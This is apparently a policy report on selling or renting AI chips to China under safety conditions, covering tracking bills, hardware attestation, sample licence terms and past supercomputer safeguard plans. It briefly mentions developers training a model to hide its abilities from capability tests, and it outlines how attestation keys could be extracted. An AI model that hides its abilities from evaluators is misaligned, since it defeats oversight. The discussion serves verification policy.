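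Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The tool now covers over 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would provide only about 1 per cent of the computing power that King estimates the main American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. The tool also runs on servers that the cloud company controls, so a company that wants to deceive Nvidia can uninstall it, although Nvidia would presumably notice when the reports stopped.

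Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, offers three ways to track exported chips: data-centre inspections, written company declarations, or signals from the chip that reveal its location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

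Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, giving the last approval its sponsors needed. Congress has passed that bill every year for over half a century, but the Act was not yet law. It would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. As Faisal describes it, the Act covers where chips are but not what they compute.

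Another bill in the same package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China then couldn't buy the chips on which Fleet Intelligence supports attestation. Faisal reports that Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200 there under licence. For now, the United States may have hardly any legal sales to China to which it could attach such checks.

### How soon could it work?

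Ansari's survey, from April 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. These are the ratings for the mechanisms that matter most here:

| What the verifier wants to know | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
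|---|---|---|
| Whether the declared chips are in the building | Inspection | Deployable now |
| Roughly where a chip is | Signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Which firmware a chip runs | Attestation with commercial chips | Near-term |
| The same, when the owner is a hostile government | Hardened attestation | Requires R&D |
| How many operations a chip performed | Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
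| Whether a declared training run took place | Signed logs and re-running | Requires R&D |
| Whether a job followed agreed rules | FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

Nobody has built the mechanisms that could show how an excluded state used its chips. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. If the companies had started in April 2026, the system would come into wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

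Scher and Thiergart also expect the vast majority of their mechanisms to need years of research. Their main exception is one version of FlexHEG, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. They wrote this in November 2024, and 17 months later Ansari still placed FlexHEG among the mechanisms without prototypes. Limited funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms generally. By comparison, Tencent's rental contract alone is worth $1.2 billion.

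A supplier that wanted to sell a limited batch under conditions could probably move faster than these dates suggest, because only the chips in that batch would need the new feature, rather than most of the world's chips. Baker and colleagues worry about having to make millions of sensors, but the number needed for 10,000 chips is manageable. The supplier would still have to do the research first and then allow time for outside experts to try to break the result, which Baker and colleagues say chip companies rarely arrange.

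### When the excluded state holds the chips

Researchers have broken commercial attestation when they had physical access to the machine. This risk is tolerable in an ordinary cloud, because the host guards the building and would lose its customers if it attacked the machines itself. But when chips are sold to an excluded state, the party under inspection has physical control of them for years. It can take some to a laboratory and destroy a few in the process. If it manages to copy a chip's key, it can use another computer to sign reports that appear to come from that chip. The verifier will then receive valid reports showing approved software running in an approved place while the chip is used for something else.

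Ansari thinks that current techniques could in principle defend against a company that only wants to avoid a reporting duty, because such a company will mostly look for mistakes in the software. A better-funded group could try to extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. A government can cut chips open and alter their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical.

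The threat therefore depends largely on whether an attack has to be repeated for every chip. If it does, the Chinese developer in the example might free a few dozen of its 10,000 chips, too few to matter for frontier training. If its engineers instead found a flaw common to all B200s, they might free the whole cluster. Manufacturers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after the sale, so the supplier would have to replace the chips or stop trusting their reports. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024 alone, according to a count by Intel that Baker and colleagues cite.

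Ansari proposes aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, since nobody can guarantee that a chip will resist tampering completely. Inspectors would then examine a random sample. If the developer had opened 5 per cent of its chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one opened chip about 95 per cent of the time. The excluded state would have to let the inspectors in and allow them to choose the chips, and the inspectors would have to recognise any damage.

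Renting avoids part of this problem, because a tenant would need the host's help to attack a chip, and a host that helped would risk losing its supply of new chips. Attestation is therefore more trustworthy for rented chips than for sold ones, although suppliers need it more for the chips they sell.

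## How would a licence tied to safety commitments work?

A usage licence lets a customer use compute for stated purposes and a stated period, and the issuer renews it only if the customer has met the conditions. A cloud host can enforce the licence without new technology by closing the customer's account when it lapses. If the customer owns the chips, they need a hardware mechanism that stops them from running when the licence lapses.

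### How a chip would check its licence

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe operating licences for chips fitted with a FlexHEG, the proposed secure processor covered in the previous section. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the issuer's public key in the secure processor.
2. The issuer writes a short file that names one chip, sets any limits on its use and gives an expiry date. It signs the file with its secret key.
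3. The owner loads the file, and the secure processor checks the signature and the chip's identity.
4. A clock on the device counts down to the expiry date. If the owner has not loaded a new file by then, the chip shuts down or falls back to a restricted mode.

A licence expires without a shutdown command, so the owner gains nothing by disconnecting the chip from the internet. But the issuer has to wait until the current licence runs out, whereas a rented account can be cut off almost immediately. A Chinese developer with 10,000 B200s, running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, could perform 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations in the last week of a licence and 7 × 10²⁵ in the last 90 days. If the issuer decided to withdraw access the day after granting a one-year licence, the developer could still complete the 10²⁶-operation run from earlier sections almost three times. Weekly licences would cut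 the wait to a week at most, but a lost message or a dispute in the issuer's office could then stop a cluster whose owner has done nothing wrong.

An operating licence lets the issuer single out one user. The issuer could also refuse to renew the licences of chips that a government had reported as lost. Aarne and Petrie worry that such chips might be in a secret data centre. They also describe a ruleset that applies to every chip automatically and might block any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Nobody can use the ruleset to punish one company, because nobody decides case by case. However, it can contain only rules that a chip can check.

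### Which promises can anyone check?

The table lists conditions that a safety licence might contain, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Condition | What a verifier can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No publishing of untested weights | Whether the weights are online | Nothing, but nobody can recall them |
| A cap on training compute | Billing records for rented chips; declared jobs and chip time for owned ones | Training on other chips |
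| Tests before release | Whether the tests took place and what the results were | Dangers that the tests do not cover |
| Secured weights | Locks, access logs and limits on outgoing data | A single copy |
| Incident reports | The reports that arrive | Incidents that nobody reports |
| No military use | Who the customers are and who owns them | What someone does with the results |

Aarne and Petrie consider it "relatively feasible" to enforce limits on inputs such as the number of operations. Such a limit gets weaker with time, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. The issuer would need to lower the limit from time to time, which is easier if licences are short-term.

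Verifying limits on what a model can do would be "technically quite difficult", because the tests would have to work even on a model whose developer had trained it to hide its abilities. Released models are easier to check, because a verifier can put the same questions to the public service and to the model it tested, and compare the answers. A developer that secretly trained a forbidden model would also expose itself by releasing it. It could keep the model for internal use, but Aarne and Petrie expect fewer companies to do so as training gets more expensive, since they could not sell the result. The expense would do less to deter an army, which doesn't need to sell the model.

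One proposal for securing model weights is to build chips that let a model move only to other approved chips. Until such chips exist, inspectors can judge whether a developer's security is good but can't prove that nobody has copied the weights.

If a developer may lose its licence by reporting an incident, such as the theft of its model, it will be tempted to keep quiet. A sensible licence would therefore carry much heavier penalties for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

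The ban on military use, which matters most to many American politicians, is the hardest to check. Aarne and Petrie point out that it would be hard for a chip to detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone "whether it is dropping packages or bombs". A licence can still require the developer to name its customers, so that officials can investigate them.

### A sample licence

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 10,000 B200s from a Japanese host, which requires a US licence under the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security could probably impose most of the following terms under its existing powers. The numbers are illustrative.

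1. Scope: The licence names the developer, its ultimate parent, the host and the building, and lists the chips by serial number.
2. Term: It lasts one year. Within that year the account runs on 30-day permits, which the Bureau renews automatically if the month's evidence is complete.
3. Training: The developer announces any run above 10²⁵ operations in advance and needs separate approval to go beyond 5 × 10²⁵. The whole cluster would take 64 days to reach that cap.
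4. Tests: An outside tester checks each announced model for the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, once halfway through training and again before release.
5. Weights: The developer keeps the weights in the building until the model passes. The host limits outgoing data so that a terabyte file cannot leave unnoticed.
6. Incidents: The developer reports any theft of weights, serious misuse or loss of control over a model within 72 hours. A prompt report does not count as a breach.
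7. Military use: The developer declares that no military body will use the compute or the models trained on it, and gives the Bureau a list of its large customers on request.
8. Evidence: Each month the host sends the Bureau its billing records, the developer's list of jobs and the tester's results.

The test comes halfway through training because the threat of a cut-off is more effective during a run than after it. A developer in the middle of a run has a lot to lose because it needs the same chips for another month. Once the run is over and the weights are in Shanghai, a cut-off would deny it only future compute, and a developer that already planned to leave the host would lose nothing.

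Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the breach:

| Breach | Response |
|---|---|
| A late or incomplete report | A warning, with 14 days to correct it |
| More than 10% of a month's compute unexplained | The next permit covers half the chips until the developer explains the gap |
| An undeclared large run, or release of an untested model | Suspension while the Bureau investigates, for up to 60 days |
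| False evidence, a refused inspection or proven military use | Revocation, and no new licence for two years |

Ten per cent of a month's compute is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A tenant at the November rule's threshold can perform that many in 90 days without a licence, so a stricter limit would achieve little.

The Bureau would give written reasons for any suspension or revocation, which the developer could then appeal to a panel of three. Each side would choose one member, those two would choose the third, and the panel would decide within 30 days. Meanwhile, the developer would keep access to 300 chips to serve models that had already passed their tests. A host could normally supply that many without a licence, because it is below the November rule's threshold. The Bureau would have to agree in advance to accept the panel's decisions, because Congress has left companies few ways to challenge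 the Bureau in court.

A version of the licence for chips in China would be much harder to write, because reports from the chips would have to replace the host's billing records and traffic limits, and the hardware to produce such reports is still at the research stage.

### Who should issue it?

The United States could issue licences like this one on its own, and fairly soon. But the holder would depend on a government that might end its access for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a dispute over rare earths. A developer that expects to lose access whatever it does has little reason to obey the conditions. Binding deadlines and an outside appeal panel would help, but a US president could presumably still abandon them in a crisis.

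A coalition of supplier states could be steadier than a single supplier. Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace plan, members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers to a common safety standard, sharing the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and keeping non-members from undermining the arrangement, partly by denying them chips and cloud compute. He thinks the United States and its allies could do this because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

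A central organisation would write the standards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safety, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose its supply of chips. In effect the state holds the licence, so if its ministry is lax, all of its companies could lose access, including careful ones.

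Benefit-sharing gives states a reason to join. The benefits O'Keefe lists include cash, subsidised use of advanced models and computing capacity reserved for running them. He warns that a state might take these benefits and then leave, keeping the chips and model weights. That risk is a good reason to provide compute through expiring licences or rented accounts, because a departing member would have much less to keep. He also acknowledges that nobody knows whether members' compliance could be verified at an acceptable cost. The plan assumes that private companies do most frontier development. Governments may be reluctant to regulate their own AI projects, or to be strict with a company they regard as a national champion.

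O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Aarne and Petrie would build the international agreement into the chips. A few major states or blocs would act as approvers, and their keys would be in every secure processor. All the approvers would have to sign each new ruleset, which would expire after a fixed time, for example three months, so that owners could not keep using an old one. If the approvers failed to agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the current rules.

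If the approvers were the United States, China and the European Union, China could veto a US proposal to lower the cap on training runs. If China also refused to extend the existing rules, hoping to extract a concession before everyone's chips stopped, the other two could extend them without it. But any two approvers could together refuse an extension to extract a concession from the third. The veto also lets the government least worried about AI decide how quickly the rules tighten.

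An approver might cheat by agreeing to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a secure device that numbers every signature, so that two conflicting rulesets could not be in force at once.

Aarne and Petrie would limit the effect of expiry by guaranteeing a baseline of use. A chip whose rules had lapsed could still work in a small cluster with slow connections, or run models that the approvers had previously declared safe. If diplomacy broke down, a hospital could keep running its diagnostic model, but frontier training would stop. They expect this baseline to be very hard to build, and it would probably be missing from early versions.

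For operating licences, as opposed to general rules, they suggest that one major state's signature could be enough to keep a chip running. Disabling a company's chips would require every major state to refuse to sign. This would protect a Chinese developer from American pressure, but it would also let Beijing renew a developer's licence even if the developer had broken every commitment in it. If China is one of the signatories, the United States could no longer cut off Chinese companies by itself and would have to rely on the automatic rules, which for the foreseeable future would mainly be limits on the size of training runs.

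### Should compute be traded for safety?

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023. After an eight-day visit to China in 2026, he wrote in the New York Times that the controls had failed, and he explained his proposal in an interview with The Wire China. He said that Chinese models were only about six months behind and that Chinese developers publish their weights. He argued that criminals would soon be able to download a model as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

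Mallaby wants both governments to review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. He expects other countries to follow because none has its own supply of the technology. He calls loosening chip controls in return "a trade worth considering", but would not lift them before China had agreed to anything. His evidence that China might agree is thin. It comes from about 30 conversations, and the man who translated his book into Chinese warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but moving faster.

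Mallaby's terms are easier to verify than most. The United States would know within hours if a Chinese company published forbidden weights, because everyone could download them. It could also test Chinese models after release to see whether the official reviewers were doing their job. Neither check needs special hardware. However, the evidence would arrive only after the dangerous model was in circulation, and a penalty could not undo the release. The United States would also learn nothing from the deal about models that China kept for its own use.

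Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal. He recalls that when the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. He favours narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold its methods for extracting sensitive data from models and its specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

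Singer doesn't explain in detail why the trade would be bad, but a strong reason is that the United States would deliver chips that work for years in return for promises it mostly could not check. The talks he proposes avoid this problem because an American laboratory benefits from learning a better test even if no Chinese company ever uses it, though they don't oblige anyone to test anything.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for keeping export controls out of the safety talks. They reject offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models. They argue that China would see pressure on those models as an attempt to hold it back, and that Washington encourages open models at home. Instead of negotiating, they would have each government explain what it was doing about a risk and do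 it whether or not the other followed. Their example is from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made this depend on the other.

Promises of this kind need hardly any verification because each side already wants to keep them, so they are unlikely to include anything a side would rather not do, such as capping training. But separate talks could still help prepare for a licence. The tests in the sample licence are of little use unless both sides trust them, and neither country has a settled set of tests yet.

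The strongest opposition to a bargain comes from people who think the American lead is worth more than any Chinese promise. Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology in Biden's National Security Council, debated Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He called joint management of AI with China "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage, and said Beijing sees arms control as a trick that helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union. He also argued that export controls hurt China more each year as training runs grow. He estimated that Huawei will produce at most 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute at home to finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time.

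If McGuire is right, the United States can expect better terms by waiting, but American chips will lose bargaining value every year if China's own chip production grows quickly instead. McGuire is open to some cooperation. He recalled that Washington quietly worked with Moscow on devices that stop thieves or rogue officers from setting off a nuclear weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he would also like a safety agreement with some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

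A lead in compute doesn't depend on Chinese honesty, but it does depend on catching smugglers. It also does little about Mallaby's main worry, because a Chinese model six months or a year behind can still be dangerous if anyone can download it.

Mallaby and McGuire could both accept the United States keeping its lead until China signs a deal, but compliance would be hard to check after that. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would not be in wide use before late 2031. If the United States delivered chips to China on signing a deal in 2027, it would have no reliable way to check a training cap on them for at least four years. It would do better to release compute in stages as evidence came in, starting with rented clusters that it could get switched off.

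Aarne and Petrie have modelled whether two rival powers would stick to an agreement. In a simplified version, a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. If the first state to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, then cheating is worth:

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − *c*)

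This is less than 1 if *c* is above 11 per cent, so a state that takes the danger seriously would keep the deal. Aarne and Petrie arrive at a similar figure, about 10 per cent. A leader who put the danger at 2 per cent would cheat. But the result depends just as much on the head start. If quick detection cut the cheat's chance of winning to less than two-thirds, cheating would be the worse choice even with no danger of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on checking may hold better than one built into the chips. If one side stops cooperating with checks, the other can respond at once, whereas a state that had secretly learned to bypass the limits in its chips could get ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

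The United States could also offer access to an AI model instead of chips. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests tightly controlled access to Anthropic's Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint. China could use the model to find and repair flaws in its software, but it would not have the weights, and Anthropic could close the account at any time. This access would be much easier to take back than a shipment of B200s. However, MacCarthy and Schonander report that the idea is now "politically radioactive" in Washington.

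### What the 2026 dialogue has put on the table

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents met in Washington, where they set up a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

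On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would do this at their next meeting, in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

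The dialogue touches on two conditions in the sample licence, tests and incident reports, but only as an exchange of information. Neither government appears to have offered compute or a binding limit on its own AI. If anything, the United States reduced access to compute, since its restrictions on rented compute took effect on 19 November, the second day of the Shenzhen summit.

The incident channel could eventually support a licence condition, but its rules are still vague. Public statements do not specify who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Until the two governments define a serious incident, neither can show that the other failed to report one.

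The agenda is close to what Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander recommended, but the setting differs because trade negotiators have been running the talks. In May an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that this would pull the dialogue towards trade, including export controls. American negotiators who want to discuss only testing may therefore face, as their predecessors did in Geneva, officials whose main job is to get the chip restrictions lifted.

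## What happened when computers were supplied under conditions before?

The United States has previously issued licences similar to the sample one. In the 1980s and 1990s it sold supercomputers to countries it suspected of developing nuclear weapons or missiles, on condition that the buyers used them only for civilian work and allowed checks. Since 2024 it has attached conditions to AI chips for the Gulf states, which are not under a US arms embargo but have close ties with China. The supercomputer sales are the better evidence because enough time has passed to see how they turned out.

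### The supercomputer safeguard plans

A fast computer lets weapons designers simulate a nuclear explosion instead of setting one off. Cray Research, an American company, introduced its first supercomputer in the mid-1970s, and by the early 1980s Japanese companies could build such machines too. In 1984 US officials responded with a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan for exports to every country except Canada and Japan, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). Japan set up a similar system, but American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced it less strictly and that Japanese rivals were selling in markets closed to American companies.

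By the early 1990s the plan applied to any computer that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second (195 MTOPS). An H100 performs about ten million times as many, though on shorter numbers. *High-Performance Computing* (1994), by the American and Russian computer scientists Goodman, Levin and colleagues, distinguishes "hard" controls, which prevent misuse, from "soft" controls, which detect it. Under the hard controls, citizens of restricted countries could not enter the site, and the computer ran only approved programs and had no network connection. Under the soft controls, staff inspected the usage logs every day and recorded how each program behaved. Typically the manufacturer's technicians ran the computer in a closed-off building, and the customer received only the results.

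The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out a standard plan from the 2000s. Buyers in countries such as China and India had to accept terms including these:

- They would use the computer only for activities that the Bureau had approved, and never for work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons.
- They would not move it, resell it, upgrade it or combine it with other computers without permission.
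- Their security staff would approve every user, change passwords at unpredictable intervals, inspect programs where necessary and keep the logs for two years.
- Nobody would use the computer remotely without the Bureau's permission.
- They would admit US inspectors at short notice and show them the programs, the logs and the list of users.

The Bureau required the full set of conditions only where it saw a particular risk. Most commercial buyers just had to sign a statement about how they would use the computer.

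Under the plan, remote users had access to the computer if they could create, load or run a program, but not if they only entered data into an approved program, as a bank's customers do. By that definition, a company that rents chips has access to them, but a person who chats with a finished model does not. The January 2026 rule goes further, since it is also meant to keep military users away from algorithms trained on the chips. In separate guidance, the Bureau said that each remote site with full access might have to sign its own addendum to the plan. A similar clause today would bind a tenant such as Tencent directly, not just through its contract with the host.

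Officials could still use this template. US regulations still require a security plan when a company applies to export a high-performance computer, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026.

### India's two Crays

India's weather service bought a Cray supercomputer to track the monsoon. The site refused to let aeronautical engineers use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and in May 1992 the Indian press complained of "American highhandedness", according to Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Washington Post, 1993). Cray cited the episode as evidence that the safeguards worked. They stopped people who asked openly for a forbidden use, but an approved user who passed off a missile calculation as weather research would have been harder to stop. Goodman and colleagues warn that logs of who ran which program,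 and for how long, are not enough to identify "the higher-level problem being solved".

The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered another Cray supercomputer, for $10 million. The company built it in about 1990, and the first Bush administration then spent two years arguing over how to keep it from being used for weapons. India gave up waiting in December 1992. (Johnston describes a four-year review that ended in 1993.) Cray couldn't find another buyer because the technology was by then 11 years old.

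Meanwhile the Indian government had put $10 million, the price of the Cray, into developing a supercomputer. Within three years its scientists produced the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. Auerbach put the newest Param at 28 times the power of the Cray India had ordered, though far below Cray's best. The newest Param cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. India did not need anyone's permission to use its Params for nuclear work.

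India managed this quickly because it could buy the parts. The Param ran on transputers, British processors that engineers could easily connect in large numbers. Goodman and colleagues report that the manufacturer had made over a million of them and that the main distributor had an office in India. The United States controlled finished supercomputers, but anyone could order the components. Writing software that made hundreds of processors work together efficiently was much harder, so the figure of 28 probably overstates how much more useful work a Param could do.

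Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the lost sale "a horror story" for both American business and non-proliferation. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, thought it vindicated the policy, which he compared to refusing an assault rifle to someone who can make his own pistol. According to Johnston, others on his side argued that the delay had held back India's secret weapons work and that no foreign competitor had taken the sale. None of them seems to have shown how much time India's weapons designers lost.

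Five years later the Indian competition looked weaker. India had replaced one old Cray but had not caught up with the American industry. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), said the capabilities of Indian, Chinese and Russian machines were "believed to be limited". It also suggested that these countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other foreign suppliers.

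The dispute also shows the harm done by indecision, since the United States ended up with neither the sale nor the oversight that would have come with it. India had accepted safeguards on its weather computer, and Cray thought those proposed for the Bangalore machine were adequate. A quick refusal would have saved Cray the expense of building the machine, and a quick approval with strict conditions would have let American officials see what at least one Indian laboratory was doing.

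### When exporters checked their own customers

China also bought an $8 million Cray for weather analysis, in a sale the United States approved in 1993, according to *Current Risks*, a Stanford student project. Soon afterwards the Clinton administration relaxed its export controls on computers more generally. In 1993 it raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, and in 1995 it let civilian buyers in China and Russia have computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, with the exporter deciding whether a buyer was civilian.

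In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that Chelyabinsk-70, one of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, had bought computers from Silicon Graphics, the Californian company that by then owned Cray. The head of Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had told his company that the machines were for environmental science. Johnston notes that the laboratory's website described its work on nuclear explosives, and that the Commerce Department had listed the laboratory in a directory for American exporters. A few minutes of checking would have shown that the buyer worked on nuclear weapons. The sale might never have become public if the minister had not boasted about it.

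In April 1997 a Commerce official testified that China had 47 American supercomputers. Two months later, reports put the number of machines rated above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) in the hundreds. Chinese buyers had bought machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added processor boards to exceed the limit. The standard safeguard plan forbids such upgrades, but buyers of machines below the limit did not have to sign one. The Chinese government said it used the computers for weather forecasting, earthquake prevention and research. That may have been true of most of them, but the United States had no good way to find out. The Republican majority of a Senate subcommittee reported in January 1998 that no supercomputer in China had been checked before licensing or after delivery.

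In November 1997 Congress had already reacted to the sales with a law that required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India and Russia, and required the Commerce Department to inspect the machines after delivery. In June 1998 China agreed to allow inspections, but it treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that a Chinese ministry carry out the checks, and ruled out any check more than six months after a computer arrived. The two sides had completed one inspection by mid-November.

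Better access would have helped only a little. In a companion report, GAO found that the inspections confirmed where a computer was but not how anyone used it. Commerce officials told the auditors that they no longer reviewed usage logs, had made no short-notice visits and did not monitor any computer remotely. They regarded compliance with safeguard plans as the exporter's responsibility. The plans still contained strict terms, but the government had largely stopped enforcing them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes the control system as "ineffective" in its subtitle.

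### Foreign users of American supercomputers

While some officials tried to control supercomputers abroad, others worried about foreigners using them in the United States. In early 1985 the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities. That July the Defense Department said it would try to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars away from nearly all American supercomputers, including those at the four centres, according to *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985).

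Many academics objected to the plan. Robert Rosenzweig, president of the Association of American Universities, said it would make faculties "the policemen of advanced technology", as *Curb on Campus Computers* reports. The American Physical Society warned that restrictions on unclassified facilities would damage research and eventually threaten the country's technological lead, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*. The Foundation had wanted the universities to accept limits on access, but it dropped the requirement for Illinois and Cornell after an exchange of letters and visits. Its general counsel said the Foundation would have to enforce a national policy if the president signed one.

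The universities were what would now be called hosts, and they refused to screen users even when the government paid for the computers. A Foundation official told Physics Today that if a university paid for its own supercomputer, the government could do little except refuse visas to Soviet researchers. The government has a similar problem today with commercial compute rentals in Virginia.

The campus dispute returned in January 2026, when Congressman John Moolenaar alleged that Chinese universities involved with the army appeared to have credentials for the Foundation's supercomputing network, according to FDD's *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026). The allegation suggests that the Foundation may still have trouble tracking who uses its machines, though having an account doesn't prove that anyone used it for weapons research.

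Goodman and colleagues nevertheless thought that remote or on-site use of government-run computers in a NATO country was the safest way to give Russian scientists access. The Russians couldn't take the machine apart, and they would lose access in an international crisis. The main difficulty, which had already caused trouble, was telling one application from another while they ran.

The paper proposed building trust in stages. A team of Russians would first train at a Western university, then write programs at home and test them on the Western computer. If that went well, the partners would install a small machine in Russia under joint supervision and add processors, memory and software each year, as long as nobody used it for forbidden work. The Russians would always have the next upgrade to lose by cheating. This is a better incentive than a single large delivery, and it could suit rented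 AI chips even better, since a host can also reduce a tenant's allocation. It would still depend on someone noticing the cheating. One of the paper's Russian authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to that laboratory illegally and, as GAO notes, received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

### AI chips for the Gulf

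The Gulf states have needed licences for advanced AI chips since 2023, mainly because US officials feared that the chips would end up in China. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with G42, an AI company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. They signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had drafted in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft (2024), the two companies promised to comply with US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI.

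Microsoft can fine G42 for breaking the agreement and take the case to arbitration in London, as Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) explains. Microsoft therefore need not rely on Emirati courts, and it could seize G42's assets in many other countries. The standard text of the safeguard plans had nothing comparable, and the main threat in it was loss of access. But the agreement leaves enforcement to Microsoft, which earns money from G42 and whose president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board as part of the deal.

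The US government added its own conditions when it licensed chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates in December 2024. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Inc. Arabia's *US Approves AI Chip Export for Microsoft-G42 UAE Partnership* adds that the licence barred people under US Treasury sanctions and restricted model training by people from the embargoed countries. These terms mostly concern who uses the chips, so they would do little to stop an approved Emirati customer from training a dangerous model.

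Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the Emirates, according to its *UAE Perspectives*. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft counted by processing power, the total is about 107 million TPP, or a fifth of the cluster that Tencent rents in Japan. Microsoft credits the licences to its "substantial work" on cybersecurity and national security conditions. This is Microsoft's own account of its compliance, though it presumably had to satisfy the Commerce Department too.

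Officials spent months helping to broker even this modest supply deal and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government, which frustrated both Microsoft and the Emiratis, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Carnegie warns that Washington lacks the staff to negotiate dozens of such deals at once.

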